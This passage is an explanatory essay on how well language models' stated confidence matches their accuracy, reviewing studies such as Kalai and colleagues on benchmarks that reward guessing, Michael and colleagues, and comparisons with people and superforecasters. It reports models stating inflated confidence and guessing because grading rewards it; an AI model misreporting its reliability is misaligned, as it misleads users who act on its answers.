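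The most encouraging results come from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics, updated them as news came in, and received Brier scores. Some volunteers, chosen at random, took a training module of under an hour, which covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Over four years, they scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained forecasters. Average confidence across the tournament exceeded accuracy by only about 3 points, with most of the excess in the most confident forecasts. The volunteers had chosen to take part, and the organisers picked questions that would have a clear answer by a set date, so the conditions were close to those of a weather forecaster.

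## How language models state confidence, and how well it matches their accuracy

The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project gave one probability per forecast, and that was the only available measure of their confidence. Researchers use "confidence" for three different numbers from a language model, which can differ widely for the same answer.

### Three measures of confidence

The first is token probability. A model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", rescale them to add up to 1, and treat the chosen letter's share as the model's confidence. This works less well for free text, because the model assigns probabilities to wordings rather than claims. It can split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" even though every likely wording names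 the same city.

Agreement among repeated answers gets around that problem. Researchers put the same question to the model many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and count how often the commonest one comes up. This is expensive, since each question needs many answers. With multiple choice they can compute agreement directly from the token probabilities. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, define it for a question with $M$ options as

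$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when a single option has all of it.

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. It is the only one of the three measures that most users see. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match the other two measures.

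Suppose a model gives 97 percent to one wrong option out of four and 1 percent to each of the others. Its token probability for that option is 0.97 and its consistency is 0.88, but it has only a 1 percent chance of picking the right option. Its stated confidence could be almost any number, but would probably be 85, 90 or 95. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) found that the two models it studied mostly gave values like these, whatever the question.

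Researchers haven't settled which measure is best calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which stated confidence did worse than the other two. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probability in GPT-4o and two Llama models, but those models had written out their reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is nearly certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this spoils the comparison.

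### How training creates and damages calibration

Text prediction rewards calibrated token probabilities. During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a continuation follows some phrase a fraction $q$ of the time and the model gives it probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

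which is lowest when $p = q$. For a continuation that appears 70 percent of the time, a model that gives it 90 percent has an average penalty of 0.76, against 0.61 for one that gives it 70. Like the Brier score, this rule punishes overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

Kalai and colleagues generalize this argument to explain why $\delta$, the miscalibration term in their theorem, should be small after pretraining. Suppose a model puts 80 percent of its probability on statements above the theorem's cut-off, but only 70 percent of the training text consists of such statements. Scaling those probabilities down a little and the rest up would reduce the penalty, and $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the penalty under that adjustment. A training procedure that can make the adjustment will keep making it until the slope is near zero. This guarantees only a weak kind of calibration, in which the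 model's total probability above one cut-off roughly matches the share of such statements in the training text. If most sentences about a topic in that text repeat a myth, a well-calibrated base model will repeat it about as often.

Post-training can make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart that OpenAI published in 2023, which shows GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which shifts a model toward outputs that earn a higher reward. GPT-4 was well calibrated before this training and less so afterward.

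Suppose, for example, that a model's training data supports a 60 percent probability for answer A and 40 percent for answer B. If the model picks each answer at those rates, it is right 52 percent of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 60 percent of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes its probability for A toward 100 percent, although A is still right only 60 percent of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) summarises work by Xie and colleagues that fits this account. They found that training a model to imitate examples tends to leave its confidence calibrated, while training it to maximise a reward makes it overconfident.

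Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings will also teach models to state higher confidence if people prefer assured answers. The same training removes some common misconceptions, so it can make a model more accurate but less well calibrated.

### When guessing pays

The tests that developers use to compare models add to the problem, because most never penalise a guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

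They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and grading accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score from giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ turns that condition into $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. So the best policy is to answer exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0$ a wrong answer loses no points, so one should always guess. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The user in the first section who lost 4 by acting on a wrong answer was applying this rule with a threshold of 80 percent.

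In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. Applying the penalties to these results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

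| Threshold $t$ | Points lost per wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores higher than the newer model, but with even a mild penalty for wrong answers it scores far lower. The newer model still answers too readily by this standard. It was right on only 46 percent of the questions it attempted, so at $t = 0.5$ it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Neither model had been told about a penalty, though.

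Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in the past, the American SAT. In a talk about the research on language models, Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". The argument shows that current grading rewards models for guessing, but not how much less they would guess if the grading changed.

### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

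Michael and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of stated confidence and registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The six chat models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

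Overall, the models' average confidence was 88 percent and their average accuracy was 79 percent. Weighting the published results for each question set by its number of questions lowers these figures to 81 and 72 percent, but the gap is still 9 points. The gap varies widely across the six sets. The table shows simple averages over the eleven models.

| Question set | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
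|---|---|---|
| SAT reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |
| SciQ, science questions | 91% | 96% |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval, life expectancy | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval, judging a given answer | 69% | 52% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95 percent right. The other seven, including the two Claude Sonnet reasoning models, got 29 to 45 percent right, but their average confidence ranged from 64 to 90 percent. The instructions limited written reasoning to 100 words, which probably hurt any model that didn't reason separately before writing its response.

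In HaluEval, the model received an answer, which the prompt presented as the model's own earlier work, and had to give the probability that it was correct. Researchers had fabricated about half of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the answers 96 percent likely to be correct on average, while o3's average was 54 percent, close to the 52 percent that were correct.

LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues created for the study, controls difficulty much better. Each question gives an American's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for that guess. The best possible guesses would fall within the given range 56.8 percent of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models came within 4 percentage points of that, so the test mostly measures how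 well they estimate those probabilities.

With a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the actual probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5 percent and the actual probability was 92.0 percent. Confidence was too high at the narrow margin and too low at the wide one, which is the hard-easy effect that psychologists found in people. Noise can produce this effect in a model too, but it doesn't explain why average confidence over the whole set was also too high.

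Reasoning models did much better on this test than chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme of the chat models. Its confidence averaged about 80 percent and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question, so its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty.

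Some of that advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the models' explanations for specific figures from the tables. It found strong signs of them in about 71 percent of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but in fewer than 1 percent from the two Claude Sonnet models. On responses with no such signs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.037, far better than Claude Haiku 3's 0.270. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE was 0.071, only slightly better than the chat model GPT-4o's 0.084. Reasoning probably helps, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

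### The claimed Dunning-Kruger effect

If overconfidence grows as accuracy falls, weaker models will tend to look more overconfident than stronger ones. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) take this pattern as a sign that incompetent models, like incompetent people, do not recognise their incompetence. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks.

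| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

The artefact that inflates the human version of the effect also affects these results. Average confidence varies by less than 14 points across the models, while accuracy varies by almost 58, so each model's overconfidence depends mainly on how many questions it got wrong. If all four had written "95 percent" every time, Kimi K2 would still have looked by far the most overconfident, even though it would have shown no less insight than the others.

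The pattern also depends on one doubtful result. Kimi K2 scored 6.6 percent on HellaSwag, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent. Over 1,500 questions, that is too large a shortfall to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to read many of the model's answers, perhaps because they were in the wrong format or were cut off. Ghosh and Panday don't report checking for this. They also report a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence, which averages 86 on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 35, yet they cite the 41 as evidence that the model adjusts its confidence well.

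The trend disappears without Kimi K2, because the most accurate of the remaining three models is not the best calibrated. More accurate models were also not consistently better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.104 for Kimi K2, 0.175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.140 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.011 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to doubt that greater ability should always bring better calibration. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in the language, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

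### Whether a model's confidence is about itself

A model could be well calibrated without any knowledge of its own abilities, just by recognising which questions are generally hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate this kind of recognition from self-knowledge. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and compared the yes-or-no replies with the models' performance.

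Their analysis treats each model as if it had a hidden difficulty rating for every question and replied "no" whenever the rating exceeded that model's cut-off. Two models can then have the same ratings even if one replies "yes" far more often. On factual questions, the models largely shared the same ratings and differed mainly in their cut-offs.

The more telling test compares two models on the questions that one replies it can answer and the other replies it can't. If the replies reflect each model's own abilities, the first model should do better on these questions, but it hardly ever did. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics, and even this weak relation disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy.

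The average judgment of the whole group was also at least as informative as a model's own. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's own judgments, repeated 20 times, predicted which of its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the average judgment of all the models. The group did better in six of seven such comparisons and practically tied in the other. An average over many models is less noisy than one model's judgment, so this result would be weak evidence without the pairwise one.

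One set of mathematics problems looked like an exception, with a relation of 0.072. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that reasoning models were often solving the problem in order to state whether they could. They don't count this as self-knowledge, which is reasonable given their question. The distinction matters much less to a user, because a model that tries a problem before stating whether it can solve it is more useful than one that relies on intuition.

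On general-knowledge questions, the models' shared difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.59 with how hard the questions were for them, but this fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed. The rating is useful for identifying very easy and impossible questions, but much less useful for those in between, where users most need a warning. The ratings were based on single yes-or-no replies, so a finer scale might have revealed more.

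Lee's experiment tested newer models on a much narrower task. She showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was about hockey tickets. These are the results when the models had no information about where the answers came from.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
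|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

For five of the six models, confidence either had no relation to whether an answer was right or was higher on wrong answers. Lee concludes that stated confidence mainly indicates which model produced it. The table fits that conclusion, but the experiment can't establish it in general, because all of the more than 3,000 judgments concern the same three texts. Lee chose those texts because their obvious cues mislead, which makes them trick questions in the sense of the previous section.

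### Training models to state better confidence

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, as Steyvers and colleagues did with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model each training question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They then calculated how accurate the model tended to be at each level of agreement and trained it to state that figure as its confidence. For example, if answers with 80 percent agreement were right 65 percent of the time, the model would learn to state a confidence of about 65 percent.

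On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy stayed about the same. On school mathematics, its AUROC went from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.76. The gains were smaller on medical and legal questions that the training hadn't covered.

Yax and colleagues studied what such training teaches, using ten fairly small models. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. The researchers then trained each model, together with a simple gauge that reads its internal activity, to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. The correlation rose to 0.73, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the first comes from what the models wrote and the second from the gauge.

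The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed consistency on less familiar ones. For one model trained and tested on different branches of medicine, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The difference matters most when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because its consistency is then high and its accuracy is near zero. The trained confidence was far too high on many such questions. This training can teach a model to flag answers that vary between attempts, but it helps much less with errors the model repeats consistently.

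### Whether a stated percentage reports a belief

When a colleague says she is 80 percent sure, listeners assume that the number reflects a confidence that also guides her actions, such as whether she would bet on the claim or check it first. It is less clear that a language model's stated percentage reflects anything that guides what the model does.

There is some reason to think a model's stated confidence can be compared with a person's. The gauge that Yax and colleagues trained could predict accuracy only because a model's internal activity carries information about how likely it is to be right. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' percentages rose and fell with the true odds, as a person's considered estimates would. Chat models gave a multiple of 5 on that test 91 percent of the time, but this is not a decisive objection, because people also round their probabilities, and their answers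 also change with how a researcher asks.

However, much of the variation in stated confidence looks like a habit of expression. Moran and Whiting found that models that answered "yes" unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others. In Michael and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had almost the same accuracy on true-or-false trivia (85 and 86 percent), but Gemini's average confidence was 99 percent and o3's was 83 percent.

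Steyvers and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the idea that models draw on a single underlying belief when they express confidence. They trained models to state their confidence as a percentage and to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. A person with a settled degree of belief about each question could use it for both tasks, but training the models on one task didn't reliably improve the other. Only training on both together brought broader gains. This suggests the models had learned two separate skills, though two models are too few to settle the matter.

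Users are therefore safer treating a current model's stated percentage as a reading from an unfamiliar instrument than as testimony. The percentage may carry information, but they need that model's record on similar questions to know how often its "90 percent" answers are correct.

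## Studies that gave people and language models the same questions

Several studies since 2024 have given people and language models the same questions, which helps show whether a model is a better or worse adviser than a person. Most of them tested models that developers have since replaced, so a study's date matters when judging whether its results apply to current models.

### Confidence on new reasoning problems

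Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, wanted questions that no model could have memorized, so they took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and used a logic program to derive further facts from them. For example, if Haruki Murakami is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the program derives that he is located in Japan. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the derived facts into 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They checked 2,000 of these by hand for ambiguity and used them to compare people with models.

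The 545 people in the comparison came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In January 2025, each answered ten questions and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that each answer was right. To reward honesty, the researchers picked one question and drew a random number between 0 and 100. If the number was below the participant's stated confidence, she won a prize for a correct answer. Otherwise, the number became her percent chance of winning the prize. Someone who was 60 percent sure but claimed 90 would do worse on a draw of 80, because she would win only if her answer was right, while an honest report would have given her an 80 percent chance. The researchers asked the five models for a percentage without offering this incentive.

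| | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points |

The models' overconfidence ranged from 22 to 59 points on the full set of 10,000 questions. People and GPT-4o got nearly the same share of the 2,000 questions right, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap between them.

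The choice of questions might explain some of it. Sun and colleagues generated them with a method that some of them had built to detect hallucinations in language models. GPT-3.5 got only 35 percent right, while random guessing would have got about 50, so something about the questions must have led it to the wrong answer. They may be trick questions for models, as the one about Irish potatoes is for people.

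The models' measured overconfidence also depended on how the researchers asked. They had each model rate its facts and its reasoning separately, and multiplying the two percentages gave a lower figure than the model's confidence in its answer. On the full set, this cut GPT-4o's overconfidence from 30 points to 24 and o1's from 22 to 17, still far more than the people's 4 points. People also used the bottom of the scale much more often than the models did, saying in nearly 35 percent of their answers that it was 50:50 whether they were right.

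### What a drop in confidence means

Average overconfidence covers all answers, but on answers given with full confidence, the better models in the same experiment were slightly less overconfident than people. When people said they were 100 percent sure, they were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for GPT-4o and 92 percent for o1.

When they were less than fully confident, the models did much worse than people. For every 10-point drop in stated confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points and GPT-4o's fell by more than 26. At a stated confidence of 90 percent, people were right about 75 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was right less than 60 percent of the time.

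The models' overconfidence grows as they become less sure, which Sun and colleagues call a strong Dunning-Kruger effect. That label is misleading, because a small drop in confidence is a useful warning if accuracy falls steeply with it. Confidence accounted for 9 percent of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right, 8 percent for o1 and 11 percent for Llama 3.1, compared with 5 percent for people. For the two weakest models it was 2 percent or less. None of these figures is high, but the better models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people's did.

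These models resemble Agent B in the first section, whose labels were wrong but informative. A user with GPT-4o's record on these questions could read its "100 percent" as 84 percent and its "90 percent" as slightly over 50 percent, but without that record, the "90 percent" would badly mislead them.

### People who see a model's answer

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues tested what users do with such figures. They had 1,161 new participants answer ten of the same questions, then let them revise their answers and their confidence. One group revised without help. Another saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, with the model chosen at random for each question, and a third also saw the model's stated confidence.

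| | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% |

Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2, compared with having no help. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6 over the same baseline. The three models averaged about 70 percent right on these questions, so people who saw an answer were roughly as accurate as they would have been if they had copied it every time. They were also much more confident than people who had no help.

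Most of the harm came from answers the models were less sure of. When a model's confidence was 90 percent or lower, its answer was right only about half the time. Seeing an answer that a model rated between 80 and 90 percent didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 if they also saw the percentage. Answers rated above 90 percent raised people's accuracy by 10 to 13 points and their overconfidence by at most 4 points.

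People evidently took "85 percent" to mean that the answer had an 85 percent chance of being right. They could see that the model might be wrong, but they had no way of knowing that answers it gave with that confidence were right only 50 percent of the time. The participants saw a yes or no without an explanation and had no record of the model's past answers, so the experiment may overstate how far an experienced user would be misled. It could also understate the problem, because a chatbot normally gives a fluent argument along with its answer.

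### Judging one's own score

People usually have a better idea of how a quiz went after taking it than before. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025, *Memory & Cognition*) tested whether this is also true of language models. Over two years, the researchers gave people and successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (earlier called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku the same tasks: predicting American football games and Academy Award winners, answering trivia questions, and identifying drawings in a game like Pictionary. Both the people and the models estimated their performance before starting and again after finishing.

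In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, Bittel reports that people and models had fairly similar success rates and that both tended to be overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people's estimates moved closer to their actual scores, while the models' estimates, if anything, went up. Trent Cash, the lead author, gives the example of people who expect to get 18 questions right, get 15, and then guess that they got 16.

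The most striking result came from Gemini, which predicted that it would identify 10.03 of the 20 drawings on average, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. The gap between the two models suggests that this version of Gemini could hardly interpret the drawings at all, so its score is weak evidence of how often models fail. Its later estimate is more useful for judging whether models notice their failures, since a person who could make nothing of 19 drawings would be unlikely to claim to have recognized most of them.

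Daniel Oppenheimer explained that a model asked a question such as the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfect confidence. The researchers chose future events and ambiguous drawings to expose the weakness, so their results apply to questions that a model can't look up.

One part of the project, on predicting football games, had a different result. A conference poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), also called *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, reports that ChatGPT was well calibrated, Bard was marginally overconfident, and people were very slightly underconfident. Football games are hard to predict, and the confidence of both people and ChatGPT seems to have reflected that. Neither the people nor the models were much good at telling which of their predictions would come true. The relation between confidence and correctness was between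 0.05 and 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, with no reliable difference among the groups.

### Hard questions and quiz players

A model that misjudges its score may also fail to distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions at high-school, college and expert level. Like people, the models were more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. GPT-4o got about 95 percent of high-school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 3 points. On expert-level chemistry, it got 35 percent right and its calibration error was 49 points.

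This comparison is weaker than the others because the people and the models answered different questions. Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain the trivia quizzes that Moore and Healy had given people, so they compared Moore and Healy's published results with the models' results on science exams.

Xu and colleagues also found that much of the problem came from asking for an answer and a confidence rating together. When they showed a model ten questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly, then collected the answers separately, GPT-4o's ECE averaged 13 points across the nine subjects and levels, down from 23. On expert-level chemistry it fell from 49 to 16. (The paper's table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, so the 58 percent improvement it reports for GPT-4o is Claude's.) People may have a similar experience, since it is hard to doubt an answer after working it out. But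 the researchers also found that a model stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman and higher confidence when told to answer as an expert, although its accuracy hardly changed, which is further reason to think that part of its stated confidence is a style of speaking.

A quiz tournament can test confidence without asking players for percentages. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used 243 questions by professional-standard writers, each a series of clues that starts obscure and ends easy. A player who presses the buzzer stops the reading and has to answer. In the paper's example, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so players have to judge when they know enough to buzz. Seventeen teams of experienced players competed against GPT-4o, GPT-4 and a small Mistral model. The models buzzed when the token probability of their guess exceeded a fixed threshold.

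The models buzzed in with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. GPT-4 was especially prone to hasty answers early in a question, when it had few clues. One clue about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while the human players answered "Alice Walker".

The people's advantage doesn't seem to come from knowing more. Sung and colleagues had 15 players write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, people would have buzzed more than half the time on most questions, while the models stayed below 45 percent. Most of the human teams were less accurate than the best models for much of each question, but they had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes.

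But the tournament favoured people in two ways. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guess after each sentence and were told to keep it wrong until at least the second-last sentence. The researchers also set the models' buzzing threshold using older questions that weren't written to fool a model. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will be too low when high-probability guesses are wrong unusually often. People could become more cautious as they saw the questions, but the models' threshold was fixed.

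GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject category, which also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion. GPT-4 had a worse ratio than people in every category. The tournament shows that skilled players judged their knowledge better than GPT-4 did, but whether they judged it better than GPT-4o depends on the measure.

### Scientists predicting experiments

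Among these studies, specialists had the largest advantage over models. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 405 questions about the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments were published after 31 March 2025, so the results couldn't have been in the models' training data. Respondents read a description of the experimental set-up and what the scientists measured, then predicted the outcome by choosing an option, giving a number or writing a short explanation, depending on the question. The respondents were 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a separate group of experts who served as the human baseline.

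The models predicted between 14 and 26 percent of the outcomes correctly and the experts about 20 percent, so a few models were more accurate than the experts. Sehwag and colleagues also asked both groups how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. As the experts' ratings rose from lowest to highest, their accuracy rose from about 5 to about 80 percent. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave, and didn't rise with their stated confidence either.

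This would matter more to a laboratory than overall accuracy. If it acted only on predictions about outcomes rated highly predictable, it would be right about 80% of the time with the experts and about 20% of the time with the models.

How much weight the 80 percent can bear depends on how many answers lie behind it. The experts' overall accuracy limits that number. If they were right at least 5 percent of the time at every rating, then at most a fifth of their answers can have been in the group that was 80 percent right, because

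$$0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 20\%$$

With one answer per question, that would be at most 81 answers, and possibly far fewer, so a few lucky predictions could change the figure considerably. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck, since a rise in accuracy from 5 to 60 percent, rather than 80, would still be impressive.

Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training and evaluation data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that models still lack something experts have. They have published the data and code, so others can check the result. Another possible explanation for the gap is that specialists recognize experiments similar to ones from their own laboratories and know from experience that such experiments have similar results. Models learn mainly from published papers, which seldom record how often a procedure failed before it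 worked.

### Newer models against one volunteer

The best result for models comes from *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used newer models and a much weaker human comparison. Fifteen models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each and gave their confidence in every answer as a percentage. A quarter of the questions involved imagining physical events, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter were calculations, and a third quarter asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

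The human baseline was one volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question. These are the results for that person and some of the models.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
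| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Two models had a better Brier score than the volunteer, but only by 0.002, less than either model's score typically varied between runs. A second volunteer could easily have beaten both models or finished far behind them. The volunteer could search the web, and the paper describes no such access for the models.

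The volunteer was less accurate than both leading models but made up for it by better judging which answers were likely to be right. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, as Agent A did, the Brier scores would have been 0.208 for the volunteer, 0.182 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Varying their confidence from question to question cut these scores by about half for the volunteer, 44 percent for Claude and 28 percent for Gemini. Gemini's score therefore owed more to its accuracy than the volunteer's did.

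The unknowable questions helped everyone here, because anyone who recognizes one can say "25 percent" and take only a small penalty. Still, five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than they would have had by guessing at random and saying "25 percent" every time.

### Forecasting world events

Questions about the future have an advantage over quizzes, since no one can have memorized the answers. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and AI systems on two kinds of these questions. According to Epoch AI, one kind comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other is generated automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

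In October 2025, superforecasters still forecast more accurately than language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample (lower is better). Models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public, whose median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, just behind the superforecasters, to 22nd.

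In July 2026 the institute made a stronger claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some of the leading systems combine commercial language models with other models trained for forecasting, so the result isn't purely about chatbots. In one snapshot of the rankings, from Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, the superforecasters were still first with 69.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Lightning Rod's system, Foresight-v3, scored 67.7, and the company has an obvious interest in calling that a tie. Several AI systems were close enough to the superforecasters that the difference could be due to chance.

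"Parity" here rests on a comparison in which superforecasters and AI systems no longer answer the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

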